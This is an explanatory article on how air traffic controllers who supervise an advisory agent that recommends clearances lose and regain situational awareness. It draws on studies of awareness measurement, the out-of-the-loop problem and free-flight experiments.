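# Air traffic controllers supervising an advisory agent: how situational awareness is lost, what that does to intervention, and how it is restored

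## What a controller does and what an advisory agent changes

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and moving along their routes without needless delay. Each controller watches a block of airspace, called a sector, on a radar display and issues instructions, called clearances, to the pilots flying through it. Computers already help monitor traffic by matching radar returns to flight plans, labeling each aircraft and raising an alarm when two are about to come too close, but people still make most of the decisions. An advisory agent is software that helps with those decisions by recommending clearances, which the controller accepts, changes or rejects.

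Controllers who supervise an advisory agent have to catch its mistakes. To do that, they need an up-to-date understanding of the traffic, which they build largely by directing it themselves. An agent that takes over that work may therefore make them less able to notice when its advice is wrong.

### A few minutes at the radar

En-route controllers handle aircraft between the climb away from one airport and the descent to another. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, run by EUROCONTROL, does this above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, broke the job there into steps. He watched two controllers on duty for two hours each, talked to them as they worked and compared what he saw with earlier task studies. Two people staff each sector. The executive controller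 talks to pilots and has the final word, while the coordinating controller makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors. From here on, "the controller" means the executive controller.

At the start of a shift, the controller going off duty briefs the replacement for a minute or two on weather, active military areas and any flights already turned off their route to solve a problem. The new controller then begins monitoring. For example, a northbound airliner might call in while climbing through 31,000 feet to a cruising level of 37,000. A direction finder draws a circle around the transmitting aircraft on the radar display. The controller looks up its type, destination and cruising level on a flight strip, which at Maastricht is a window on the screen. Students at the training college of NATS, the British air traffic service, still use paper strips and write down each instruction they give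 on them.

Controllers find most conflicts at this first contact. A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will come too close if nobody acts, and controllers check for them pair by pair, even in heavy traffic. They compare heights first because that quickly rules out most pairs. Rules assign odd and even levels to flights heading into opposite halves of the compass, so a level flight can meet only traffic from some directions, plus anything climbing or descending. Here an eastbound flight is cruising at 35,000 feet, and the northbound one has to climb through that level. So the controller looks at the tracks, sees that they converge, and only then works out the timing, which takes the most effort. Shallow crossing angles are harder to judge than right angles. A tool at Maastricht can extend both tracks and show how close the two aircraft will get horizontally and when, but the controller has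 to work out the vertical separation. Suppose the two will be within 5 nautical miles of each other in four minutes.

If the conflict is more distant, the controller might wait, since a change of wind or a clearance to another flight often resolves it. De Rooij found that busy controllers tend to act at once, which saves them from having to monitor the conflict. For most conflicts, controllers use standard solutions learned in training and on the job. One that fits here is to stop the climb at 34,000 feet until the eastbound flight has passed. The controller gives the clearance over the radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens to this readback for a wrong number or a reply from the wrong aircraft. A little later, the controller checks the flight's label to see whether the aircraft is levelling off as instructed.

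Controllers can also send a clearance as a text message over a data link, which lets them instruct several flights at once while talking to another. However, replies are slower than by voice, and international guidance advises against using the data link for urgent instructions.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

The separation minimum in this kind of airspace is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft can fly directly above another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart.

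Trainee controllers learn a stricter standard than that. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that NATS teaches, called ensuring separation, in which a controller should leave the traffic in a state where the minimum will hold even if nobody issues another instruction.

The controller could have let the northbound flight climb straight to 37,000 feet, expecting it to be above the other aircraft in time. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would pass 36,000 feet after three minutes and twenty seconds and have its 1,000 feet of clearance before the four minutes were up. At 1,000 feet a minute, which a heavy aircraft or warm air might produce, it would be level with the other aircraft at 35,000 feet after four minutes unless someone noticed the slow climb and stepped in. With the climb stopped at 34,000 feet, separation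 doesn't depend on anyone stepping in. Even if the radio failed a second after the readback, the northbound aircraft would level off and pass 1,000 feet below the other.

Software can apply the same test. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents a research agent, Mallard, that simulates every aircraft's plan forward and flags any pair that would breach the minimum. It then flags the pairs that would breach it if radio contact with the whole sector failed. NATS assessors marked down two other agents for failing to ensure separation, even though no aircraft had come too close in those runs.

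This kind of error is awkward for anyone supervising an agent, because a clearance can be unsafe while everything on the radar display looks normal, and it may well turn out fine. To spot the error, the supervisor has to consider what would happen if the climb were slower or the pilot took longer to respond, not just where the aircraft are now.

### The picture

Controllers can answer such questions because they hold what they call the picture, a mental model of the traffic that includes their plan for it. The incoming controller forms a first version during the handover briefing, and monitoring is largely keeping it current.

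Researchers use a broader term, situational awareness, and most follow the account that Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave in the 1990s. She divided situational awareness into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, such as that the northbound flight is passing 31,000 feet and climbing. The second is understanding what they mean, such as that the climb will take the flight through the level of another aircraft on a converging track. The third is projecting what will happen next, such as that in four minutes the two aircraft will be within 5 miles of each other and, if the climb is slow, at the same height. A controller can reach the first level without the others, and might read both aircraft's labels correctly but never connect them.

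When an alarm goes off, the controller's picture of the traffic is useful because it includes the plan. Maastricht's last-resort warning, the short-term conflict alert, flashes about two minutes before a predicted loss of separation. It projects each aircraft's present motion forward and ignores the level at which a clearance will stop the climb. Suppose the northbound flight is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute towards its limit of 34,000. Two minutes in, it passes 33,000 feet, the alert projects the climb on to 35,000 feet just as the paths meet, and the warning flashes. The controller who stopped the climb knows why the alert has gone off and needs only to check that the aircraft levels out. De Rooij reports that controllers treat many such alerts this way, having either dealt with them already or judged them premature. Someone who had only approved the clearance, paying it little attention,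 would have two minutes to work out whether the danger was real.

### From warning to acting

A conflict alert warns the controller of a problem but doesn't propose a solution. An advisory agent does, and some systems do more than advise. These differences are usually measured on a ten-step scale. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives a version meant for controllers' tools. At step 1 the computer offers no help with the decision. At step 4 it suggests one action, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at step 10 it acts without involving the human. The scale covers only decisions, so a conflict alert stays at step 1 however good it is at finding conflicts. Europe's official plan for modernising air traffic control uses a scale from 0 to 5, which matches the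 ten-step scale only roughly.

| Kind of system | What the software does | If the controller does nothing | US step | European level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Warns that two aircraft will come too close | The conflict remains | 1 | 0 |
| Display of options | Marks which headings, speeds or levels are safe | The conflict remains | 2 | 1 |
| Advisory agent | Recommends a clearance or a short list, and may transmit it on approval | The conflict remains | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
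| Acts unless vetoed | Announces a clearance and sends it when the time runs out | The software's clearance goes out | 6 | 3 |
| Acts alone | Chooses a clearance and sends it | The software's clearance goes out | 7 to 10 | 4 to 5 |

The middle column matters most for safety. If a controller using an advisory agent stops paying attention, a conflict goes unsolved, but the alerts that back up the agent may still catch it. With a system that acts unless vetoed, the same lapse lets a bad clearance reach the cockpit. The distinction is less clear in practice than the table suggests, because an advisory agent whose controller approves everything on sight works almost like a system that acts unless vetoed.

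Controllers can also accept advice in different ways. The National Research Council distinguished between speaking a recommended clearance over the radio and sending it by data link with a single keystroke. It also proposed limiting automation according to how predictable the result is. The outcome of handing an aircraft over to the next sector is easy to foresee, but a clearance is less certain because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply, so the council wanted such decisions kept towards the lower end of the automation scale.

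### Out of the loop

In the same conflict with an advisory agent, the northbound flight calls in, and within a second or so the screen shows a recommendation to stop its climb at 34,000 feet. The controller reads it and presses a key to send it to the aircraft. The clearance is the same as before, but the controller has issued it without comparing the levels, judging the crossing angle or working out a solution.

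An operator is out of the loop when they have lost awareness or skill because automation does the task, and are therefore slow or inaccurate in taking over. The classic argument for expecting this comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on automated industrial plants by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Those failures are rare and tend to be difficult, so stepping in takes more skill than ordinary running did, along with a good knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. People maintain that skill and knowledge by doing the task, which the automation now does for them.

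De Rooij considers the problem still largely unsolved after forty years, and cites a case in which air traffic controllers lost practice without any new automation. When traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers reported that their skills were slipping, and they needed extra simulator time to stay proficient at high traffic loads. This evidence is self-reported, and working light traffic differs from supervising software that handles heavy traffic. But it does support one step in Bainbridge's argument, that skills fade without practice.

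Unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, a controller with an advisory agent still sees every clearance before it goes out, and each recommendation gives some practice in judging traffic. But that judging takes time. De Rooij, drawing on Endsley's later work, points out that controllers who really check a proposed solution may have to do much the same analysis as if they had found it themselves, and sometimes a longer one. He compares it to sitting beside a trainee and following every move. A controller who checks this thoroughly keeps a current picture of the traffic but saves little or no effort, because saving effort means skipping some of the analysis that maintains the picture. How much effort is saved and how much awareness is lost depend on the traffic, the design of the advice and how often it is wrong.

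### What is in service in 2026

Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for NATS, wrote in January 2026 that operational tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". This is close to right as a description of how controllers resolve conflicts en route, but too strong if taken literally.

One exception is at Maastricht. In March 2024, according to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers did the groundwork, the centre introduced a tool called LORD that shows controllers which actions are safe. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) explain the idea behind it in *Solution Space Path Planning*. The display marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict for the selected aircraft, and the controller picks from the rest. The clearance menus at Maastricht already marked any heading or level that would cause a loss of separation within two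 minutes. Neither tool recommends a particular clearance, but both narrow the controller's options considerably by ruling some out, so they belong in the second row of the table.

The other exception, the arrival manager, lies outside conflict resolution. Arrival managers are software tools that work out a landing order for a busy airport and a time at which each aircraft should pass a given point. Controllers then speed aircraft up or slow them down to meet those times. The *Air Traffic Management Automation System Implementation and Guidance Document* (2022), from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, includes an arrival manager among the functions of a control centre's software. A target time leaves the controller to choose how to meet it, but a tool that also proposes a speed is suggesting an action. The NATS claim holds up better if it is only about keeping aircraft apart,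 which is the context in which Carvell and colleagues make it.

The system that comes closest to a full advisory agent is also at Maastricht. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would display conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, slides by the centre's head of development, gives some of the prototype's rules. The prototype has to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart in their predicted positions one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead, a margin that widens as prediction gets less certain. It tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, climb it as soon as possible and bring it down as late as possible. The ground system would also take over the last step of the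 controller's cycle by comparing each new level it sends with the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits.

The slides also describe Maastricht's strategy, which is to automate simple traffic completely at first and widen the range of that traffic over time. Maastricht rejected the gradual route, in which software takes on more and more of the decisions while operators monitor it, expressly to skip the monitoring stage. The people building the nearest thing to an operational advisory agent evidently want to avoid having controllers mostly watch.

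Carvell and colleagues say ARGOS was not in operation in January 2026, but they relied on a page they had consulted in June 2024. No later report of its entry into service has been found. They add that it uses hand-written rules of thumb and draws little on recent artificial intelligence. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, from the European research programme, reports tests of tools that let a controller try out a clearance or look for alternatives, both in simulations and in a trial alongside live traffic. The official European timetable puts present operations at level 0, moving towards level 1. Under that timetable, software that proposes a single best solution for the controller to approve is due by about 2035.

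These tools have been slow to enter service for reasons other than computing power. Zou and colleagues built a planner that finds a conflict-free path through a simulated Dutch sector in less than four milliseconds on average, but they did not test it with controllers. They attribute the slow uptake of such tools to low acceptance, because controllers cannot see how the software reaches its answers, and those answers may miss operational constraints or fit badly with the way controllers work. De Rooij adds that nobody has been able to prove that automatic solutions are always safe, which makes them hard to certify, and that the law still holds the executive controller responsible for the outcome. Because so few of these tools are in service, most of what researchers know about controllers supervising an agent's advice on conflicts comes from simulators.

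## Measuring what the controller knows about the traffic

In a simulator, researchers can stop the traffic and ask the controller about it, which nobody can do with real aircraft. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a guide for people who test new equipment, notes that no standard method exists for measuring situational awareness. The methods measure different things, so a controller can do well on one and badly on another.

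Much of the evidence on how methods of measuring situational awareness compare in air traffic control comes from one experiment. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) tested four methods on the same twelve experienced en-route controllers, who worked as instructors in Oklahoma City. Each controller handled five half-hour simulations. The results are suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the team used a lenient statistical threshold when deciding which measures predicted performance.

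### Freezing the simulation

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the radar display and asks questions about the traffic, such as which of two aircraft is lower. The questions come from an analysis of what the controller needs to know to do the job, and they cover all three levels of awareness. The score is the share of correct answers.

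An unanswered question is scored as wrong. For numerical answers such as altitudes, the experimenter has to judge how large an error to accept. The critical guide *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* objects that the scores show what the controller remembered but not why the rest was missing.

SAGAT measures what controllers know about the traffic without looking it up, but it interrupts their work. It suits simulator tests that compare two designs.

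Researchers can also use a freeze to test recall of aircraft positions. The controller fills in an empty map of the sector, and the researchers count the aircraft placed and measure how far each is from its true position. This captures spatial knowledge that is hard to put into words and shows which aircraft the controller has forgotten. But memory fades while the controller fills in the map, which takes time, so the test works best at the end of a run. It is also a poor measure of understanding, since a controller can place two aircraft perfectly without realising that they are in conflict.

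### Asking while the traffic keeps moving

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the display stays on and the experimenter times the controller's answers. Durso and colleagues, who developed the method, called the controller's landline. When the controller was free to pick up, the experimenter read out a question and started a timer. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer. They were usually right because they could look at the screen, so the useful measure was how long they took.

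The reasoning is that a controller with a good picture of the traffic either knows the answer or knows where to find it. But a quick answer might only mean that the controller had time to spare, so the wait before the controller picks up is worth recording separately.

The questions also interfere with the task. Zhang (2016) found that student controllers performed worse just after a SPAM question than just before it, even though they had first signalled that they were ready. Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008), in *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques*, likewise saw performance drop when they asked questions during a simple control task, although answer times predicted performance better than accuracy did. SPAM is useful for testing how quickly a controller can find information that will be on the screen in real work. It is a poor choice in the minute before planned bad advice,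 because a question about the aircraft involved could reveal the problem.

### One scene, three questions

In this example, an agent advised the slow climb described earlier and the controller approved it. The northbound flight is passing 31,000 feet on its way to 37,000. In four minutes it will be level with the eastbound flight at 35,000 feet and within 5 nautical miles of that flight. An experimenter using SPAM asks one question for each level of awareness. The two controllers and their times are invented.

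| Level | Question | Correct answer | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which flight is lower now? | Northbound | Right, 3 seconds | Right, 2 seconds |
| Understanding | Does the northbound flight's clearance take it through the other's level? | Yes | Right, 5 seconds | Right, 3 seconds |
| Projecting | If nobody issues another instruction, will they be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically when they come within 5 miles? | No | Right, 13 seconds | Wrong, 3 seconds |

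Counting correct answers puts A ahead, three to two, but averaging the times of the correct answers puts B ahead, at 2.5 seconds against 7, because that average leaves out B's mistake. A tester therefore needs both figures for each level.

Controller A had not worked out the timing in advance but knew to check the rate of climb, and a thirteen-second delay is acceptable with four minutes available. Controller B may have assumed a normal rate of climb, which would have taken the northbound flight safely above the other. B's answer is more worrying, because a controller who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to check it. In a SAGAT freeze, though, A would have had to answer the third question from memory and might also have got it wrong, and the two would then have scored the same.

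Three questions with two possible answers each are far too few to judge anyone, since a person guessing would get all three right one time in eight. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes an experiment with six yes-or-no questions per level. Even with six, a person guessing would get five or more right about one time in nine. The researchers stopped at six because more questions would have lengthened the delay after the freeze and brought long-term memory into the scores.

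*How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, describes a 2015 NASA simulation in which eight retired controllers resolved conflicts in hour-long runs. In some runs they also had to find the conflicts. In others, software found them, and the radar display hid all the traffic until there was a conflict to solve. Accuracy on SPAM questions hardly differed, averaging between 70 and 78 percent, but correct answers took 7.1 seconds when software found the conflicts and 6.1 when the controllers did. The one-second difference was statistically significant, though the researchers doubted that it meant much in practice. Hiding the traffic is also more drastic than anything an advisory agent would do.

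### Ratings, observers and eye movements

It is much cheaper to ask controllers how aware they felt. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, they rate ten items after a run. Three concern the demand on their attention, four the supply of attention they had available, and three their understanding of the situation. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the total:

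awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Controllers can fill in SART after they finish working, so it can be used where the task can't be frozen, including in live operations. But the formula mixes awareness with workload, which could mislead anyone testing an advisory agent. For example, a controller working without the agent might rate understanding at 16, demand at 15 and supply at 16, for a total of 17. With the agent, demand falls to 8, supply stays at 16 and understanding drops to 12. The total rises to 20, even though the controller reports understanding less. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) acknowledges this overlap but still uses the demand ratings to measure how much attention the task requires.

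Controllers also can't report what they have missed. Controllers in the Durso experiment rated their awareness at 45 out of 51 on average on a shortened SART, yet in other runs they noticed only about half of the planted errors. Higher ratings of understanding went with more work left undone at the end of the run. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, found that controllers did not notice their own loss of awareness when they moved from controlling to monitoring.

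Self-ratings also match factual knowledge poorly outside air traffic control. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) compared SART scores with answers to factual questions from 30 people using augmented-reality headsets. The correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was no longer statistically significant when the questions were scored more strictly. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a factual test, because a controller who feels well informed but scores badly is unlikely to ask for help. EUROCONTROL reviewed nine existing measures and proposed such a combination, pairing questions during the simulation with a questionnaire built around the elements of awareness that controllers had named.

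An expert observer can rate the controller without interrupting. The observer in Oklahoma City used the standard on-the-job training form and counted how many of its 27 categories were less than satisfactory. Observers see only behaviour and have to infer what the controller knows. This inference is reasonable when the controller is working out clearances and giving them by radio, but a controller who approves an agent's advice with a keystroke gives the observer much less evidence. Observer ratings are better suited to judging skill and teamwork in realistic exercises, preferably with more than one observer.

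Eye tracking records where and when controllers look. If a controller approved a climb without ever looking at the eastbound flight's label, they probably didn't compare the two flights' levels just then. But a controller might look at both labels and still not connect them. Eye tracking is therefore most useful for finding what a controller didn't check and when they first looked at a problem. It hardly disturbs the work, apart from calibration and sometimes a headset.

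It was unclear which bodily signals could replace SAGAT, SPAM and SART, so *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) reviewed studies that compared such signals with those three measures. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of brain measurement, on 24 and 29 people, to avoid freezing the simulation. Other researchers use brain and eye signals to decide when automation should take over more of the work.

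### Scores and interventions

The human check works only if the controller steps in correctly and in time. Durso and colleagues tested something close to this by planting errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly or failing to follow one. Controllers working alone noticed 50 percent of the errors, and SAGAT, SPAM and SART did not predict how many a given controller would notice. Controllers working with an assistant, who was cooperating with the experimenters and introduced some of the errors, noticed 54 percent. For these controllers, SAGAT answers about the present situation weakly predicted detection.

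Doing well on questions about the future was associated with a different strength, leaving less work unfinished. At the end of each run, an expert counted the control actions still needed to get every flight through the sector. Four controllers who did well on SAGAT questions about the present but badly on those about the future left 24 actions on average, while two with the opposite pattern left 8. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but a total score could clearly hide such a difference. Someone supervising an agent needs to know the current situation to catch a wrong readback, and to anticipate how it will develop to see that a normal-looking climb will end in a conflict.

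The NASA results show why testers should measure awareness and intervention together. Controllers answered questions more slowly when software found the conflicts, but they did not resolve those conflicts more slowly. They took an average of 45 seconds from detection to clearance when the software found the conflict and 68 seconds when they found it themselves, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their awareness scores did not correlate significantly with their resolution times. A tester who looked only at the answer times would have concluded that the software did harm, but the clearance times showed none. The clearance times were measured from detection, so they excluded any time during which a conflict had gone unnoticed.

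A useful test records both what the controller knew about a pair of aircraft and what they then did about that pair. A controller may know that two flights are converging and still approve bad advice because they trust the agent. Another may step in only because an alarm went off. These cases need different remedies, but an evaluator could not distinguish them from an awareness score or a count of interventions alone.

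### A dispute over the concept

Some researchers doubt that situational awareness explains anything. An accident investigator might blame a controller's failure to act on a loss of awareness when the failure is the only evidence of the loss. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticise concepts of this kind as everyday labels that people stretch to cover almost any failure and that no evidence could refute. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments measures awareness separately from performance, through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings. Researchers can therefore test whether awareness predicts performance, so evidence could refute the concept.

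That answers the charge of circularity when experimenters measure awareness before they know the outcome, as they do in a SAGAT freeze, but not when accident investigators infer a loss of awareness from the accident itself. How well awareness predicts performance is a separate, empirical question, and on it the critics' case has grown stronger.

Endsley reviewed 243 studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) and concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. She rated SAGAT as more sensitive to differences between conditions, with a success rate of 94 percent compared with 64 percent for SPAM. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected that her averages, about 0.46, included only correlations that had reached or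 nearly reached statistical significance. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell to 0.29. They objected similarly to the sensitivity figures, because a study with several results could count as a success based on only one of them.

Bakdash and five co-authors analysed 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, or about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, also reports a moderate association. Parasuraman and his colleagues were therefore right that researchers can measure awareness and test predictions based on it, but those predictions are often weak, so a design that raises awareness scores may not make control safer.

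Dan Chiappe and his colleagues question what memory tests show. On their situated view, controllers keep the general shape of the traffic and the most urgent facts in mind, and look up details such as call signs on the display. This would explain why controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about things they can normally see, and it means that poor recall need not imply poor control. Researchers can test the idea by filming controllers' eyes during SPAM questions to see which answers they give from memory and which they look up.

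Leaving details on the display works as long as something prompts the controller to look at them. Controller A found the slow climb within thirteen seconds, but only after the experimenter asked about it. When an agent's advice looks routine, the controller has to think to check without being asked.

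## What monitoring does to the controller's picture of traffic

Research on the out-of-the-loop problem builds on an experiment Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, which linked the slow reactions of people monitoring automation to a loss of situational awareness. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) still takes its definition of the problem from that work. However, the experiment did not use an air traffic control task.

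Much of the evidence from controllers exists because of free flight, an American proposal of the 1990s under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another. Controllers would watch and step in only when separation was about to fail, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know whether they could.

### Controllers who only watch

Willems and Truitt had sixteen controllers from twelve American centres each work four half-hour runs in an invented sector. In two runs they controlled the traffic as usual. In the other two they watched a recording of traffic that an expert had controlled, and were told only to monitor. Aircraft labels updated and flights passed to the next sector automatically in these runs. Each role had one quiet run, with an aircraft entering every two minutes, and one busy run, with an aircraft entering every minute.

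Controllers were tested with SPAM, the method that times answers while the traffic keeps moving. They took about the same time to answer questions about the present, such as which of two flights was higher, in three of the four conditions, but twice as long in the fourth, when they monitored busy traffic. Answer times for questions about the future, such as which flight would reach a certain point first, showed no effect of role or traffic.

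The doubling is based on very few answers. Each condition had its own run with three questions about the present, so if the questions in the busy monitored run were harder, that alone would have slowed the answers. The published statistics also appear to treat 48 answers as coming from 48 controllers, when sixteen controllers gave three each, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

A memory test at the end of each run gave firmer support. The display showed every aircraft in its final position without its label, and the controller had to put each label back. Controllers placed more labels correctly after controlling than after monitoring, and more after quiet runs than after busy ones. However, the test did not show that busy traffic hurt recall more when controllers were monitoring. It therefore supports a general loss of awareness, but not the sharp drop seen in the answer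 times.

The controllers also rated their workload from 1 to 10 every five minutes. Their ratings were lower during monitoring and stayed level, but rose gradually during active control. Afterwards, they said they had been less aware of aircraft positions and possible conflicts when traffic was busy, but they reported no such loss from monitoring. Evidently they could notice a loss of awareness when it came with hard work.

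Slow answers and forgotten labels matter most if controllers also miss conflicts. In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman tested whether they do, again with free flight in mind. They compared active control with passive monitoring in a simulation with eighteen controllers, in moderate and heavy traffic. They measured how accurately and promptly the controllers detected potential conflicts, their workload, and their memory for aircraft locations. Detection was worse in heavy traffic and worse under passive monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that future systems leave the authority to separate aircraft with the controller.

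Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that controllers who only watch traffic know less about it and are worse at finding conflicts. They provide less evidence about the cause, which a designer needs to know to judge whether an advisory agent would have the same effect.

### Remembering one's own instructions

People remember what they have done themselves better than what someone else has done for them. Willems and Truitt cite laboratory experiments from 1963 and 1978 that showed this, and the psychologist David Hopkin, who argued in 1988 that it applies to air traffic control. A controller who has turned an aircraft remembers the turn partly because they decided on it and gave the instruction. Hopkin suggested that controllers who are monitoring might need an extra task to keep them involved.

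The results of the label test fit this explanation, but the test may exaggerate the effect. A controller in charge addresses each flight by its call sign, often several times, and the call sign is part of the label. A controller who has only watched has had less practice with the information being tested. Willems and Truitt suggest another reason, that the monitoring controllers had little motive to plan because they knew pilots would not carry out their plans.

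There is also evidence against Hopkin's view that physical involvement in the task keeps the controller's picture of traffic fresh. In several experiments in the 1990s, researchers took away the flight strips on which controllers write their instructions. The results suggested that reducing the workload in this way could maintain or even improve the controllers' thinking.

These findings are compatible if memory depends mainly on making the decision and much less on writing it down. Controllers without strips still chose every clearance, while those watching a recording chose none. No experiment described here directly separates the effects of deciding and writing. If this explanation is right, software that only transmits a controller's clearance should harm the controller's picture of traffic less than software that chooses the clearance.

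### Looking where the plan leads

A plan gives the controller reasons to look at particular aircraft at particular times. For example, the controller stopped the northbound flight's climb at 34,000 feet to let the eastbound flight pass above it. The controller still has to clear the northbound flight to its cruising level of 37,000 feet, so they will check in a few minutes whether the two flights have passed each other. Someone who watched another person give the same clearance has no remaining task that would bring them back to either flight.

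Willems and Truitt tracked the controllers' eye movements and measured how predictable the order of their glances was. Their index is zero if the next object a controller looks at can't be predicted from the last one, and it rises as the controller favours certain sequences. The order was less predictable in busy traffic, and even less predictable when the controllers were in charge of that traffic. In quiet traffic, the controller's role made no difference.

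One interpretation is that controllers with a plan look wherever the plan requires next, while those without one fall back on a routine sweep of the screen. The data can't confirm this, because active controllers also have to answer pilots' unpredictable calls, which would disrupt any routine. Either way, a regular scan is poor evidence that a controller is in command of the traffic, and a tester using an eye tracker could easily mistake it for good evidence.

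Willems and Truitt found that controllers' glances at objects on the radar display were longer when they were monitoring. But in their discussion, Willems and Truitt argue that the glances were shorter, and that controllers therefore processed less of what they saw. Given this contradiction, glance length doesn't settle how monitoring affects the controller's picture of traffic.

What controllers ignore may matter more than the order in which they look. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, showed twenty controllers at the Atlanta centre replays of real incidents in which a controller had let two aircraft get too close. Each controller watched three of the fourteen incidents, all from airspace they were qualified to work. Each replay covered the ten minutes before separation was lost and stopped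 for a map test and SAGAT questions two minutes before the loss and again when it happened.

The more aircraft there were, the less the controllers could report. They seemed to neglect some aircraft and details to keep track of those they thought more important. According to Gouraud and colleagues, they were also poor at detecting the conflicts. However, nobody controlled the same traffic for comparison, and Endsley and Rodgers say it is unclear how a passive observer's awareness differs from that of someone taking part. The experiment therefore can't show that watching caused the poor performance.

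All controllers have to neglect some aircraft when traffic is heavy, and they stay safe by neglecting the right ones. Having a plan might help them choose. A controller who has separated two flights knows that the pair can be left alone for a while, but an observer has to work that out from the aircraft's movements, or guess.

### Expecting an aircraft to respond

Every clearance also tests the controller's mental model. After telling the northbound flight to stop at 34,000 feet, the controller expects a readback, then a climb at a certain rate, then level flight. If the climb is slower than expected, the controller learns something about that aircraft and can allow for it next time. Someone who didn't know about the clearance would see the same slow climb but not realize it was unusual.

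The closest thing to a test of this is an FAA study of free flight, *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997). Ten controllers from Jacksonville each worked two runs per condition, under four conditions that gave pilots progressively more freedom. The researchers froze every run four times to ask SAGAT questions. The table lists the statistically significant losses of awareness compared with ordinary control.

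| Condition | What pilots could do | What controllers knew less about |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Fly the usual airways and ask before leaving their route | (baseline) |
| Direct routes | Fly straight to their destination and ask before leaving their route | Which aircraft they were controlling, call signs, each flight's next sector, effects of weather |
| Announced changes | Fly direct and change course or level after telling the controller | Which aircraft were present, each flight's next sector |
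| Unannounced changes | Fly direct and change course or level without telling the controller | Which aircraft were present, call signs, each flight's next sector, effects of weather |

Controllers also seemed less sure which aircraft were still carrying out a clearance and whether they were complying with it, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Seven of the thirteen losses of separation in the eighty runs happened when pilots could change course unannounced, and the other six were spread across the remaining three conditions. That pattern is worrying, but it was also not statistically significant.

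The controllers in this study were not very passive, though people often cite it as evidence about passive monitoring, and Endsley and colleagues interpret it partly that way. In every condition, they gave about as many heading and altitude instructions and spent about as long on the radio, and only speed instructions became less common. With direct routes, they kept full authority over changes of course but still lost awareness on four measures. All three conditions removed the regular pattern of the airways, and the last also removed any warning of what a pilot was about to do.

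The study is therefore better evidence that controllers lose the picture when traffic becomes hard to predict. Endsley and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of their results. It might also explain why projection suffered here but not in the Willems and Truitt experiment, where the recorded aircraft followed flight plans that the controllers could consult. Some controllers adapted by asking pilots their intentions as the aircraft entered the sector. The controllers had only a few hours in each condition, and with more practice they might have recovered more of the picture.

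Controllers also reported higher workload on the questionnaires they filled in after each run, though their ratings during the runs showed no significant change. Willems and Truitt found that workload fell when their controllers switched to monitoring. The difference in responsibility plausibly explains the conflicting results. Controllers watching a recording could do nothing about the traffic, but the Jacksonville controllers still had to keep aircraft apart, and with less information. A controller who supervises an advisory agent also remains responsible for separation, so a designer shouldn't assume that supervising will be less work.

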